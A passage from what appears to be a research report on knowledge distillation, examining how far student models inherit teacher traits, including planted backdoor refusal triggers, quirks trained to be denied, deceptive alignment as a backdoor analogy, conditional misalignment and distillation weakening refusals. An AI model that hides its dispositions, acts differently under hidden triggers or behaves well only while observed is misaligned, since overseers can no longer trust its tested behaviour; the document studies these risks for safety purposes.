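*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the transfer of a skill instead of a preference. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, with no counting in the training data. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, which closed almost half the gap with the teacher. But given these accuracies, the student and teacher must still disagree on at least 35% of the test.

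A student can also learn roughly what its teacher likes without learning the teacher's exact answer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) always used the same base model for teacher and student, and measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained from training. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald sometimes made its student favour green more than emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental condition, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the answers that gained more was closely related to the teacher's, such as a colour of similar hue.

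A student's new trait may appear only in situations that resemble the training data. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same system prompt at test time, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual system prompt, it did so in 0.9%, below the 8.9% rate before training. A developer who tested this student with only one of the two prompts would misjudge its behaviour with the other.

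Suppose the bank's student shares its teacher's base model and refuses 5% of small unconfirmed transfers before distillation. Training on the teacher's answers to other requests might raise that to 40%. That would be a strong result by the standards of these experiments, but the student would still pay 60% of the transfers that its teacher refuses.

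## Distillation between different model designs

Subliminal transfer was strongest when the teacher and student shared a base model, but models with different designs cannot share one. A student whose design differs from the teacher's has its own inductive bias and can learn only from the teacher's outputs. On unfamiliar inputs, it might generalize like the teacher, in the way its own design favours, or somewhere in between.

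### A convolutional teacher and a plain student

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with two kinds of image classifier. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position and then pools their responses, so it reacts to a digit in much the same way wherever the digit lies. A plain network has a separate weight for every pixel and must learn about each position separately. Abnar and colleagues trained both kinds on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on rescaled and shifted digits. Their students learned only from a teacher's soft labels for the ordinary digits. The table gives average accuracy over four runs:

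| Network | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | none | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Plain | none | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Plain | convolutional | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Plain | plain | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional | plain | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The plain student picked up some of the convolutional teacher's way of generalizing, although it never trained on rescaled or shifted digits. A plain teacher also helped a little, so the fairest measure is how much more the convolutional teacher helped, which was 6.5 points on rescaled digits and 11.5 on shifted ones. But the student got 51.0% of shifted digits right and the convolutional teacher got 98.1%, so they must have disagreed on at least 47% of them.

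When the roles were reversed, the student almost entirely kept its own way of generalizing. A convolutional student and its plain teacher can disagree on at most about 2.5% of ordinary digits, because both are nearly always right, but they must disagree on at least 60% of shifted digits. A developer who tested this pair only on ordinary digits would not detect this difference.

### A recurrent teacher and Transformer students

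In Abnar and colleagues' second case, the task was to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the answer is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer, the design behind most large language models, can directly access any word in its input.

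LSTMs are better at this task than Transformers of similar size. Abnar and colleagues also built two Transformers that were more like an LSTM. One could use only earlier words when processing each word, and the other also applied the same layer repeatedly. An LSTM trained without a teacher got 97.7% of the test sentences right. The last column shows how much of the gap to that figure each student closed when an LSTM taught it:

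| Student | No teacher | Teacher of the same design | LSTM teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% | 24% |
| Transformer using only earlier words | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 62% |
| The same, with a repeated layer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% | 73% |

The closer a student's design was to the teacher's, the more of the gap it closed, though the gaps are small, so the shares closed are rough. Abnar and colleagues also compared which sentences the models got wrong. After distillation, the ordinary Transformer's errors overlapped more with those of its LSTM teacher than with those of a separately trained Transformer. They had also become more like the errors of an LSTM that had not taught it. The student therefore seems to have learned tendencies common to LSTMs, as well as any specific to its teacher.

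### Why transfer is partial and depends on direction

Part of the explanation for the digit results is in how a plain network learns. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, with 0 for a blank pixel, and $w_{ij}$ the weight from that pixel to unit $j$ in the first layer. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the effect of unit $j$'s total input on the loss. The teacher's probabilities influence only $\delta_j$. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the slope is always zero and the weight stays at its random starting value, however informative the teacher is. Pixels near the edge are blank in nearly all ordinary digits, and a shifted digit puts ink there. Rescaled digits probably stay mostly on pixels that the student has practised with, which would explain why the convolutional teacher closed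 about 65% of the gap on them but only 23% on shifted digits. A convolutional network doesn't have this problem because it uses the same weights at every position.

The effect of distillation direction has a different cause. Abnar and colleagues describe a convolutional network as a plain network with very strong constraints on its weights. A large enough plain student could therefore compute the same function as its convolutional teacher, but many other functions also fit the training digits, and the teacher's soft labels only make the student more likely to learn some of them. For a convolutional student, the constraints already largely determine how it handles shifted digits. Its plain teacher labels ordinary digits almost perfectly, so learning from those labels does not train it to fail on shifted ones.

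In both cases, the student extends the teacher's answers to new inputs according to *its own* bias, and the teacher can influence this only through its answers on the training inputs. The verb task supports this, because some of its training sentences contained misleading nouns, where a Transformer teacher's weakness could show in its probabilities. In a version of the task where the models predicted the next word, an LSTM without a teacher got 94.0% of the verbs right, averaged over groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns. With an LSTM teacher it got 92.8%, and with a Transformer teacher 90.8%. A student with a better bias for a task can therefore still pick up a teacher's faults if they show up in the teacher's answers on the training data.

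A teacher also makes its students more alike. Abnar and colleagues trained two plain networks from the same random start, with and without a teacher. The loss barrier between the networks was large without a teacher and small when both learned from the same one, whether that teacher was plain or convolutional. Two students of the same teacher may therefore agree well with each other, but that is weak evidence that either agrees with the teacher.

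### A disposition passed on through science answers

These teachers passed on tendencies that came from their designs, but in *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a disposition they had deliberately trained into the teacher. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 22 short decision scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the model either delays the change until the risk is gone or treats the risk as low enough to proceed. They trained one copy on the harm-avoiding endings and another on the harm-accepting ones.

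Both copies and the original model then answered ordinary questions in science and related subjects. Tang and Yen used the same questions for all three teachers and kept only those that all three could answer correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen then used hard-label distillation, training three smaller models on the text of these answers. Each smaller model had a different base model from the teacher.

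The test was ManagerBench, in which a model manages some operation and must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. For example, a delivery company's system can halve delivery times if it accepts a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each student chose to avoid the harm. Tang and Yen repeated the whole procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B:

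| Student | Teacher's base model | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | Qwen3-32B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Small | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral-Small | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
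| Granite-4.1-8B | Mistral-Small | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

With Qwen3 teachers, all three students shifted in the expected direction. The 28-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B is the largest from its three training runs. The other two gave 19 and 23 points, and Granite's three runs gave between 17 and 23, so the effect is reliable, though its size varies between runs. The original teacher's answers also made every student more cautious. As a result, Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before distillation, though less often than when they learned from the original teacher. Some of the shift is also general caution, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher became less willing to accept damage to property even when nobody was at risk.

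The Mistral results are much weaker. The two Mistral teachers differed in harm avoidance by 27 points, nearly as much as the Qwen3 teachers (31 points), but their students differed by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and almost nothing for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. A close relationship between teacher and student can't be the main factor, because Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers.

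These answers were ordinary prose, which may carry a disposition between model families more easily than lists of numbers do. The signal was hard to remove. When Tang and Yen left the teachers' divergence tokens out of the loss, the gap shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. When other models paraphrased the answers, a gap remained for every combination of paraphraser and student. Later preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but they still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's students did after the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data had the opposite effect, and all of these students then avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios. With on-policy distillation, which uses no teacher-written text, the gaps were 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite.

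The harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher avoided harm in 56.3% of scenarios, and its Qwen2.5-7B student did so in 58.7%. Based on those rates alone, the two models could have agreed on anywhere from 15% to 98% of the scenarios.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. But the teachers barely differed on these tests, so the students had almost no difference to learn. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher fulfilled 30.7% of the requests and the harm-avoiding one 31.4%. The result suggests that accepting risks in business decisions and complying with harmful requests are separate dispositions, but it is not evidence that refusal habits fail to pass between models.

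All three students and both teachers are Transformers, so no student had a fundamentally different design from its teacher. Hugging Face's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes Granite as a standard Transformer that generates text from left to right. Qwen2.5-7B is also an earlier model in the same series as the Qwen3 teacher. The experiment therefore shows that a disposition can pass between separately pretrained models from different developers, but not whether it would pass between designs as different as a plain network and a convolutional one.

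### Safety behaviour after distillation

Tang and Yen's data also show what happened to refusals when the students learned from the unmodified Qwen3-32B. The table gives the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model fulfilled. The teacher fulfilled 29.1%:

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 48.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 68.0% | 57.7% |
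| Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7% | 24.6% |

Ministral moved towards its teacher, but Qwen2.5-7B moved well away, even though the teacher refused more often than Qwen did at the start. The answers Qwen learned from contained no refusals, and training on them seems to have weakened its own tendency to refuse.

Other work finds the same kind of damage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for better reasoning systematically weakens safety, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that even distillation on harmless tasks erodes refusals in several model families. In *aiXamine* (2026), distilled Llama and Qwen models often differed more from their own base models in safety and usefulness than models from different developers differed from each other. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini,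 Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary instruction-following models resisted prompts designed to draw out harmful answers 80% of the time, while matched models that had learned to reason by distillation resisted them 20% of the time.

Most of these comparisons are between the student and its starting point or a similar model, not its teacher. A student that stops refusing may have copied a permissive teacher (high fidelity) or lost refusal behavior that its teacher still has (low fidelity). A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these cases.

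In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher and still differ substantially from it in truthfulness and ethical judgment. They suggest that the training text may contain few examples that involve truthfulness or ethics, so these behaviours get little supervision, and that a small student may use its limited capacity on the most common patterns.

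Safety can pass to a new model when the training prompts call for safe responses. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with 1.7 billion weights, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its pretraining text as safer articles and as dialogues with refusals. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining and learned by on-policy distillation on prompts from the teacher's safety texts.

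Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics, which often damages safety. Attempts to make it produce harmful answers succeeded 5.0 percentage points more often than before, compared with an increase of 11.6 points for a model given only conventional safety training. The method also improved two larger Llama models, which belong to a different family and divide text into different tokens. The student did not take on the teacher's general weakness, averaging 48.2% on tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.4% for the teacher. Shang and colleagues had chosen prompts that revealed the property they wanted to pass on. Finding such prompts is much harder when the property appears only in situations that the developer can't produce or hasn't thought of.

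### Converting a Transformer into another design

Developers can also convert an existing model to a different design. A Transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token use information from earlier ones, and a small plain network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts because every new token is compared with all the earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba avoid this by keeping a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens. A hybrid model uses attention in some layers and a running summary in the rest.

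The two designs are close enough for one to reuse weights from the other. For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers, a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Leaving aside a scaling factor, its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \text{softmax}_s(q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

where softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Without the softmax, the same sum can be built up one token at a time:

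$$H_t = H_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t H_t$$

$H_t$ is a running summary like the one a state-space model keeps. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) therefore copied a Transformer's query, key and value weights into new Mamba layers. They added a few weights, including some that control how the summary changes over time, and kept the Transformer's MLP layers. Then they trained the converted model on the teacher's outputs, holding the MLP layers fixed in the first stage. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) distills a Transformer first into attention without the softmax and then into Mamba.

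Wang and colleagues also tried the conversion with fresh random weights in place of the copied attention weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The Transformer teacher scored 2.02:

| Converted model | Attention weights copied | Fresh attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the attention layers kept | 2.09 | 7.4 |
| No attention layers kept | 3.36 | 18.2 |

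With longer training, a hybrid with copied attention weights scored 48.0% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, while one with fresh weights scored 26.2%, about what guessing would get. The close match between a converted model and its teacher therefore depends heavily on the copied weights. In this respect, these models are more like Stanton and colleagues' students that started with a large share of the teacher's trained weights than like a plain network taught by a convolutional one.

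The inherited parts may also matter for safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that moved groups of weights between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training, and locates refusal behaviour in the MLP layers and the middle of the network. A converted model may keep refusing because it still has those MLP layers, so its refusals would not be evidence that distillation taught it to refuse. The refusals may also not survive conversion, since Wang and colleagues' later training stages changed all the weights. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) warn that all such conversion methods may weaken alignment behaviours.

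Texts longer than those used in distillation test the converted models off-distribution. Wang and colleagues distilled on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, then asked the converted models to find a piece of information hidden in longer ones. Two models with 3 billion weights did this perfectly in texts of up to 10,000 tokens, better than the Llama model that had supplied their initial weights. Chen and colleagues report that hybrids made with earlier conversion methods, including this one, do about as well as Transformers on short texts but much worse on long ones. The two assessments may differ because Chen and colleagues look at far longer texts, such as those of 128,000 tokens.

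Chen and colleagues improved results on long texts by changing the student's design, keeping the attention layers that mattered most for recalling information and altering how the model tracks word positions. They also added some training on longer texts. Two converted students can therefore match the same teacher on short texts but behave differently on long ones because their designs differ, as the plain and convolutional networks did on shifted digits.

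Benchmark scores can hide such differences. Developers often report a recovery rate, which is the student's score as a share of the teacher's. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), which converts Transformers into a modern variant of the LSTM, argues that recovery rates alone don't establish that a student is reliable. It also reports the share of benchmarks on which the student matches or beats the teacher, within a set tolerance. This is a better check for weak spots, but it still measures performance, not fidelity. The paper's student beat its teacher on four text-generation tasks, which counts in its favour on this measure even though it shows that the student didn't match its teacher's behaviour.

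## Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teachers were cautious in many situations, so traces of that caution could appear in many ordinary answers. The finite-prompt problem is harder when a teacher behaves normally except under a rare condition, like the bank's teacher with a secret payment code. The default-extension argument predicts that a student that never sees the code will not learn the exception.

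### A hidden refusal

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with backdoored language models. They fine-tuned two teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger (a particular string of characters or words) and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers were a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and a Gemma model with 4 billion. They used each teacher to train two students, one made from the teacher's own base model and one from a smaller model in the same family.

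The students trained on 3,000 examples, with no demonstrations of the backdoor. The examples were either continuations of number lists or answers to ordinary instructions. For each kind, the researchers tried both hard labels and soft labels, which gives four forms of distillation. A language model then judged how often the students refused requests containing the trigger. These are the refusal rates for the trigger that transferred best:

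| Student | Before distillation | Number lists, hard labels | Number lists, soft labels | Instructions, hard labels | Instructions, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

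The teachers refused 99% and 100% of the triggered requests. With hard labels, the students refused 0% to 3%, about as often as before distillation. With soft labels on ordinary instructions, they refused between 19% and 85.5%. These refusals depended on the trigger: the Gemma student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests refused only 4% of the same requests without the trigger.

The other three triggers transferred less well. With soft labels on ordinary instructions, their average refusal rate was 22%, and the average for all four was 31%. With hard labels, the average for all four was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% before distillation. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

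Sharing a base model seems to help the behaviour transfer. With soft labels on instructions, the Qwen student that shared its teacher's base model had an average refusal rate of 28% across the four triggers, compared with 11% for the smaller Qwen student. For Gemma, the rates were 54% and 31%. But the students without a shared base model were also smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the base model from that of size. The trigger can still have some effect without shared weights.

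### Why soft labels carry more

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's output a trait affects. A broad trait, such as the preferences and skills that pass through unrelated data, shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions. A conditional trait hardly changes the text when the condition is absent, so hard labels give the student almost nothing to learn from.

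Soft labels may still carry a rare behaviour because a network rarely switches a behaviour off completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some ordinary instructions slightly resemble the trigger, and that this raises the teacher's probability of refusing them from $q = 0.0001$ to $p = 0.0004$. In 3,000 answers to such instructions, we would expect 1.2 refusals instead of 0.3, a difference that would be easy to miss. Soft labels would show the fourfold increase on every prompt.

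The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one sampled answer gives, on average, that the probability is $p$ and not $q$:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \approx 0.00025$$

Over 3,000 answers this adds up to about 0.76, which typically multiplies the odds in favour of $p$ by $e^{0.76}$, or roughly 2. Over 30,000 answers, the factor would be about 2,000. So hard labels can carry the same information, but only with much more data.

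There is some direct evidence of such leakage. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability that their models gave to each token of the fixed refusal sentence, given the preceding tokens. The Qwen teacher's typical probability was about 76% per token even without the trigger, while the original Qwen model's was below 1% even with it. Much of this difference is probably due to how readily the teacher finishes a refusal once it has begun, which soft labels on normal answers would not show. The best of the four triggers had the most in common with the wording of ordinary instructions. This also fits the leakage explanation, because the overlap gave the soft labels more chances to show which words made a refusal more likely.

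*Beyond Owls* shows that a conditional behaviour can pass to students through hard labels if there are enough of them. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Its students shared its base model and trained only on number lists, with no names or French. With soft labels on about 90,000 lists, the students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers, and never on prompts with male names. Female names that were new to both models had nearly the same effect (20.2%), so the students had learned something more general than a list of names.

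A student trained on hard labels needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers reached 17% then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The results were also fragile. The three soft-label students ranged from 15% to 39%, and when fine-tuning could adjust more parts of the network, the rate never rose above 1%.

### The comparison with benchmark knowledge

Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether an unconditional property would pass more easily through the same four forms of distillation. They fine-tuned other teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then distilled them on data that contained none of the questions. Hard labels on ordinary instructions raised the students' average score on GPQA, a set of very difficult questions, from 26.3% to 31.1%, and hard labels on number lists raised it to 29.4%.

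These gains are small for a test of 198 questions. A gain of 4.8 points is nine or ten more correct answers, and the sampling error of a single score is about 3 points. For the smallest Qwen student, the researchers also tried a clean teacher, one that had not trained on the benchmark. The clean teacher's number lists raised the student's GPQA score by 2.0 points, and the benchmark teacher's lists raised it by 3.5, a difference of three questions. With hard labels on ordinary instructions, the benchmark teacher raised the score by 5.1 points and the clean teacher produced no gain.

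The evidence from ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, is stronger for Qwen. The smallest student scored between 3.5 and 8.9 points higher with the benchmark teacher than with the clean one. Some of that difference could come from familiarity with the format, because the benchmark teacher had been trained to answer with a single letter. The smaller Gemma student's score changed by less than a point in all four cases, although it began 11 points below its teacher. At least for Qwen, a little of the benchmark improvement probably transferred, whereas the refusal did not.

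### What counts as the trigger

A student can refuse when the trigger is present without having learned the teacher's rule. The student models in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments never reproduced the teacher's refusal sentence. Some replied that they did not understand the question, and others replied that the trigger was invalid. They may have learned to refuse any prompt containing something out of place, but the researchers did not test this with other odd strings.

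*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) included such a test. It used teachers and smaller students from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and compared the trigger with six similar strings not used in training. Some teachers had learned a much broader rule than the researchers intended. The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger always at the end of a request refused 99.5% of requests with the trigger, but also 99% of those with one of the other strings.

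When their data contained no triggered requests, Sumit and colleagues' students treated the trigger like any other string, even though half of their loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities. The apparent conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' soft-label results may come from how refusals were counted. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals in the teacher's exact words, and by that measure Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored 0%.

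Sumit and colleagues then included the trigger in 5% of the students' training requests. The Qwen students now refused 95% of requests with the trigger, nearly as many as their teachers, but only 44% of requests with a similar string. Teacher and student therefore behaved differently on at least 55% of the requests with a similar string, which a test using only the trigger would not have revealed.

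The Gemma teachers showed a different mismatch with their students. Both were trained with the trigger only at the end of requests, but when it appeared in the middle, the teachers refused 44% to 89% of requests and the students refused 10% to 14%. Students without a teacher, trained on the same requests with human-written answers and the fixed refusal, also refused few requests with the trigger in the middle. So the student's training data determined where the trigger worked, even when the teacher's rule was broader.

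A safety test can mislead if it omits a condition that was present in the training data. Song and Zheng describe a case of on-policy distillation in which a student learned harmful behaviour that depended on a trigger. The student also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary test would have shown an improvement. The experiment required both a compromised teacher and prompts containing the trigger.

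In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied data in which some prompts met the condition but no answer showed the behaviour. Fine-tuning only on the examples that met the condition had little effect. When they added similar examples without the condition, the model learned the behaviour and showed it mainly when the condition held. They suggest that the contrast lets training link the hidden trait to the condition instead of to the task as a whole. A developer who tested the suspect examples on their own could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

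### Where misalignment appears

Many traits are stronger in some situations than in others, without being universal or tied to an exact trigger. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, looked at whether students inherit such a pattern. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and trained each teacher to give harmful responses in one combination. The harmful behaviour then spread unevenly to the other combinations. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher.

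With soft labels, one model can write the text and another can supply the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to separate the influence of the teacher from that of the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B students gave coherent but harmful responses:

| Teacher supplying probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
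|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in medical tutoring | Harmful in medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Harmful in medical tutoring | Harmful in sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Harmful in sports summaries | Harmful in medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Harmful in sports summaries | Harmful in sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

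The whole pattern changed with a different teacher but hardly changed with a different writer. The choice of data mainly affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave harmful responses 83% of the time and the original model 7%. Students trained on a broad mix of prompts reached 58% with hard labels, 67% with on-policy distillation and 72% with soft labels. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rates were only 26%, 25% and 32% respectively, although there were more than six times as many examples.

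This supports the similar-learning reply for models with the same base. But the students may have learned only a general tendency to give harmful answers, which their shared base model then extended across situations as it had in the teacher. Testing students with a different base model would help to check this. The misalignment also wasn't rare, since the broad mix covered all four tasks.

### A quirk without its concealment

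In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Other researchers had given each version a secret quirk and trained it to deny having one. Prasanna and colleagues distilled these teachers into students with the same base model, using soft labels on ordinary chat. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their quirks in an average of 22% of answers and the students in 65%, with each student measured at the point in training where it admitted its quirk most often.

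One quirk was to become increasingly cheerful over the course of a conversation. The training data consisted of single exchanges, which cannot show this, yet the student described the quirk in more than 80% of its answers, compared with 22.5% for its teacher. When the researchers removed examples that openly displayed a quirk, students still described their quirks about as often. Students of a teacher without a quirk rarely described the same ones.

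The results show that a student can learn about a teacher's disposition without copying the teacher's habit of hiding it. They don't show that the student's tone would actually escalate, because a student could confess to escalating without doing it. For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and then declined, perhaps because the student learned the concealment more slowly. Confessions increased much less when the student was Llama-3.1-8B, which does not share the teacher's base model.

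### Planted triggers and natural dispositions

In these experiments, researchers chose the hidden behaviour and trained it into the teacher. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this with a disposition that could arise in ordinary training. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training because it had worked out that this would let it act differently later. ARC studies the comparison through a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor and a defender tries to notice when an input activates it.

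One of the defender's strategies depends on distillation *failing* to copy the backdoor. The defender trains several students on small samples of the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote among them. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote on some input, that input is probably the trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and let $d$ be the VC dimension, which governs how many examples a learner needs and is similar to the number of weights in a neural network. The defender can win reliably, given unlimited computing, exactly when

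$$\varepsilon \ll \frac{1}{d}$$

A student needs on the order of $d$ examples to learn the ordinary behaviour, and the altered inputs are so rare that those examples will probably include none of them.

The proof assumes that the trigger is random. ARC doubts that the strategy would work against deceptive alignment, where the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. A student trained from scratch might develop this disposition for the same reasons its teacher did. In that case the disposition would be part of the default extension, and a shared inductive bias would help to reproduce it. Experiments with arbitrary triggers would then underestimate how often the disposition passes to students.

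They could also overestimate it, because intensive fine-tuning on one fixed refusal left large traces in the Qwen teacher's probabilities even without the trigger, and a disposition that developed gradually might leave fewer. For narrow refusals that developers *want* to pass on, the near-total failure of hard labels is a more direct warning.

Traits that nobody planted can also pass to students. The post *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes a student that had only been pretrained before distillation and picked up its teacher's tendency to express negative emotion. Removing the prompts and answers that mentioned the trait did not generally prevent this. But the trait was not tied to a rare condition.

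Conditional behaviour can also arise by accident, without anyone choosing a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure computer code and harmless chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code. If a developer distilled such a model on ordinary chat, the data might never include that format, and the developer would not find the problem in either the teacher or the student by asking the standard questions.

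## Similarity of internal representations

A developer with access to the weights can compare the teacher's and student's activations on ordinary inputs. If the two models represent these inputs in the same way, they may be more likely to treat unfamiliar ones alike, including those that nobody has thought to test. The strength of this evidence depends on the similarity measure, the inputs and the layer.

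### Three ways to compare activations

We run both models on the same $n$ inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives a table $X$ for the teacher, with one row per input and one column per unit, and a table $Y$ for the student. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ don't correspond, because two networks can hold the same information in different units. A useful similarity score therefore has to stay the same when we reorder the units or rotate either table. A rotation mixes the units but keeps all distances between inputs.

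The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of $M$. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 if one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

Suppose the bank's teacher has two units in the layer. One tracks the amount and the other tracks confirmation. The student has the same amount unit, but its second unit is always zero:

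| Request | Teacher's activations | Student's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Small, confirmed | −3, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Large, unconfirmed | 3, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Small, unconfirmed | −3, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Large, confirmed | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |

Here $X^\top X$ has the entries 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while $Y^\top Y$ and $X^\top Y$ each have a single nonzero entry, 36. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{36^2}{\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\times 36} \approx 0.994$$

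This layer of the student contains no information about confirmation, yet the score is almost perfect. If we use only the first two rows, which are the kinds of request in the student's training data, the score is exactly 1.

The teacher's amount unit varies three times as much as its confirmation unit, and CKA in effect raises that ratio to the fourth power. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that this makes CKA insensitive to all but the strongest patterns in the activations. They prefer an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. We scale both tables so that $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$, rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible, and add up the squared differences that remain:

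$$d(X,Y) = \min_R \|XR - Y\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

$R$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $M$. The distance is 0 for a perfect fit and at most 2. For the bank's models it is about 0.10, or 5% of the maximum, whereas their CKA is 0.6% short of perfect. Procrustes distance therefore gives the missing unit more weight than CKA does, but still not much.

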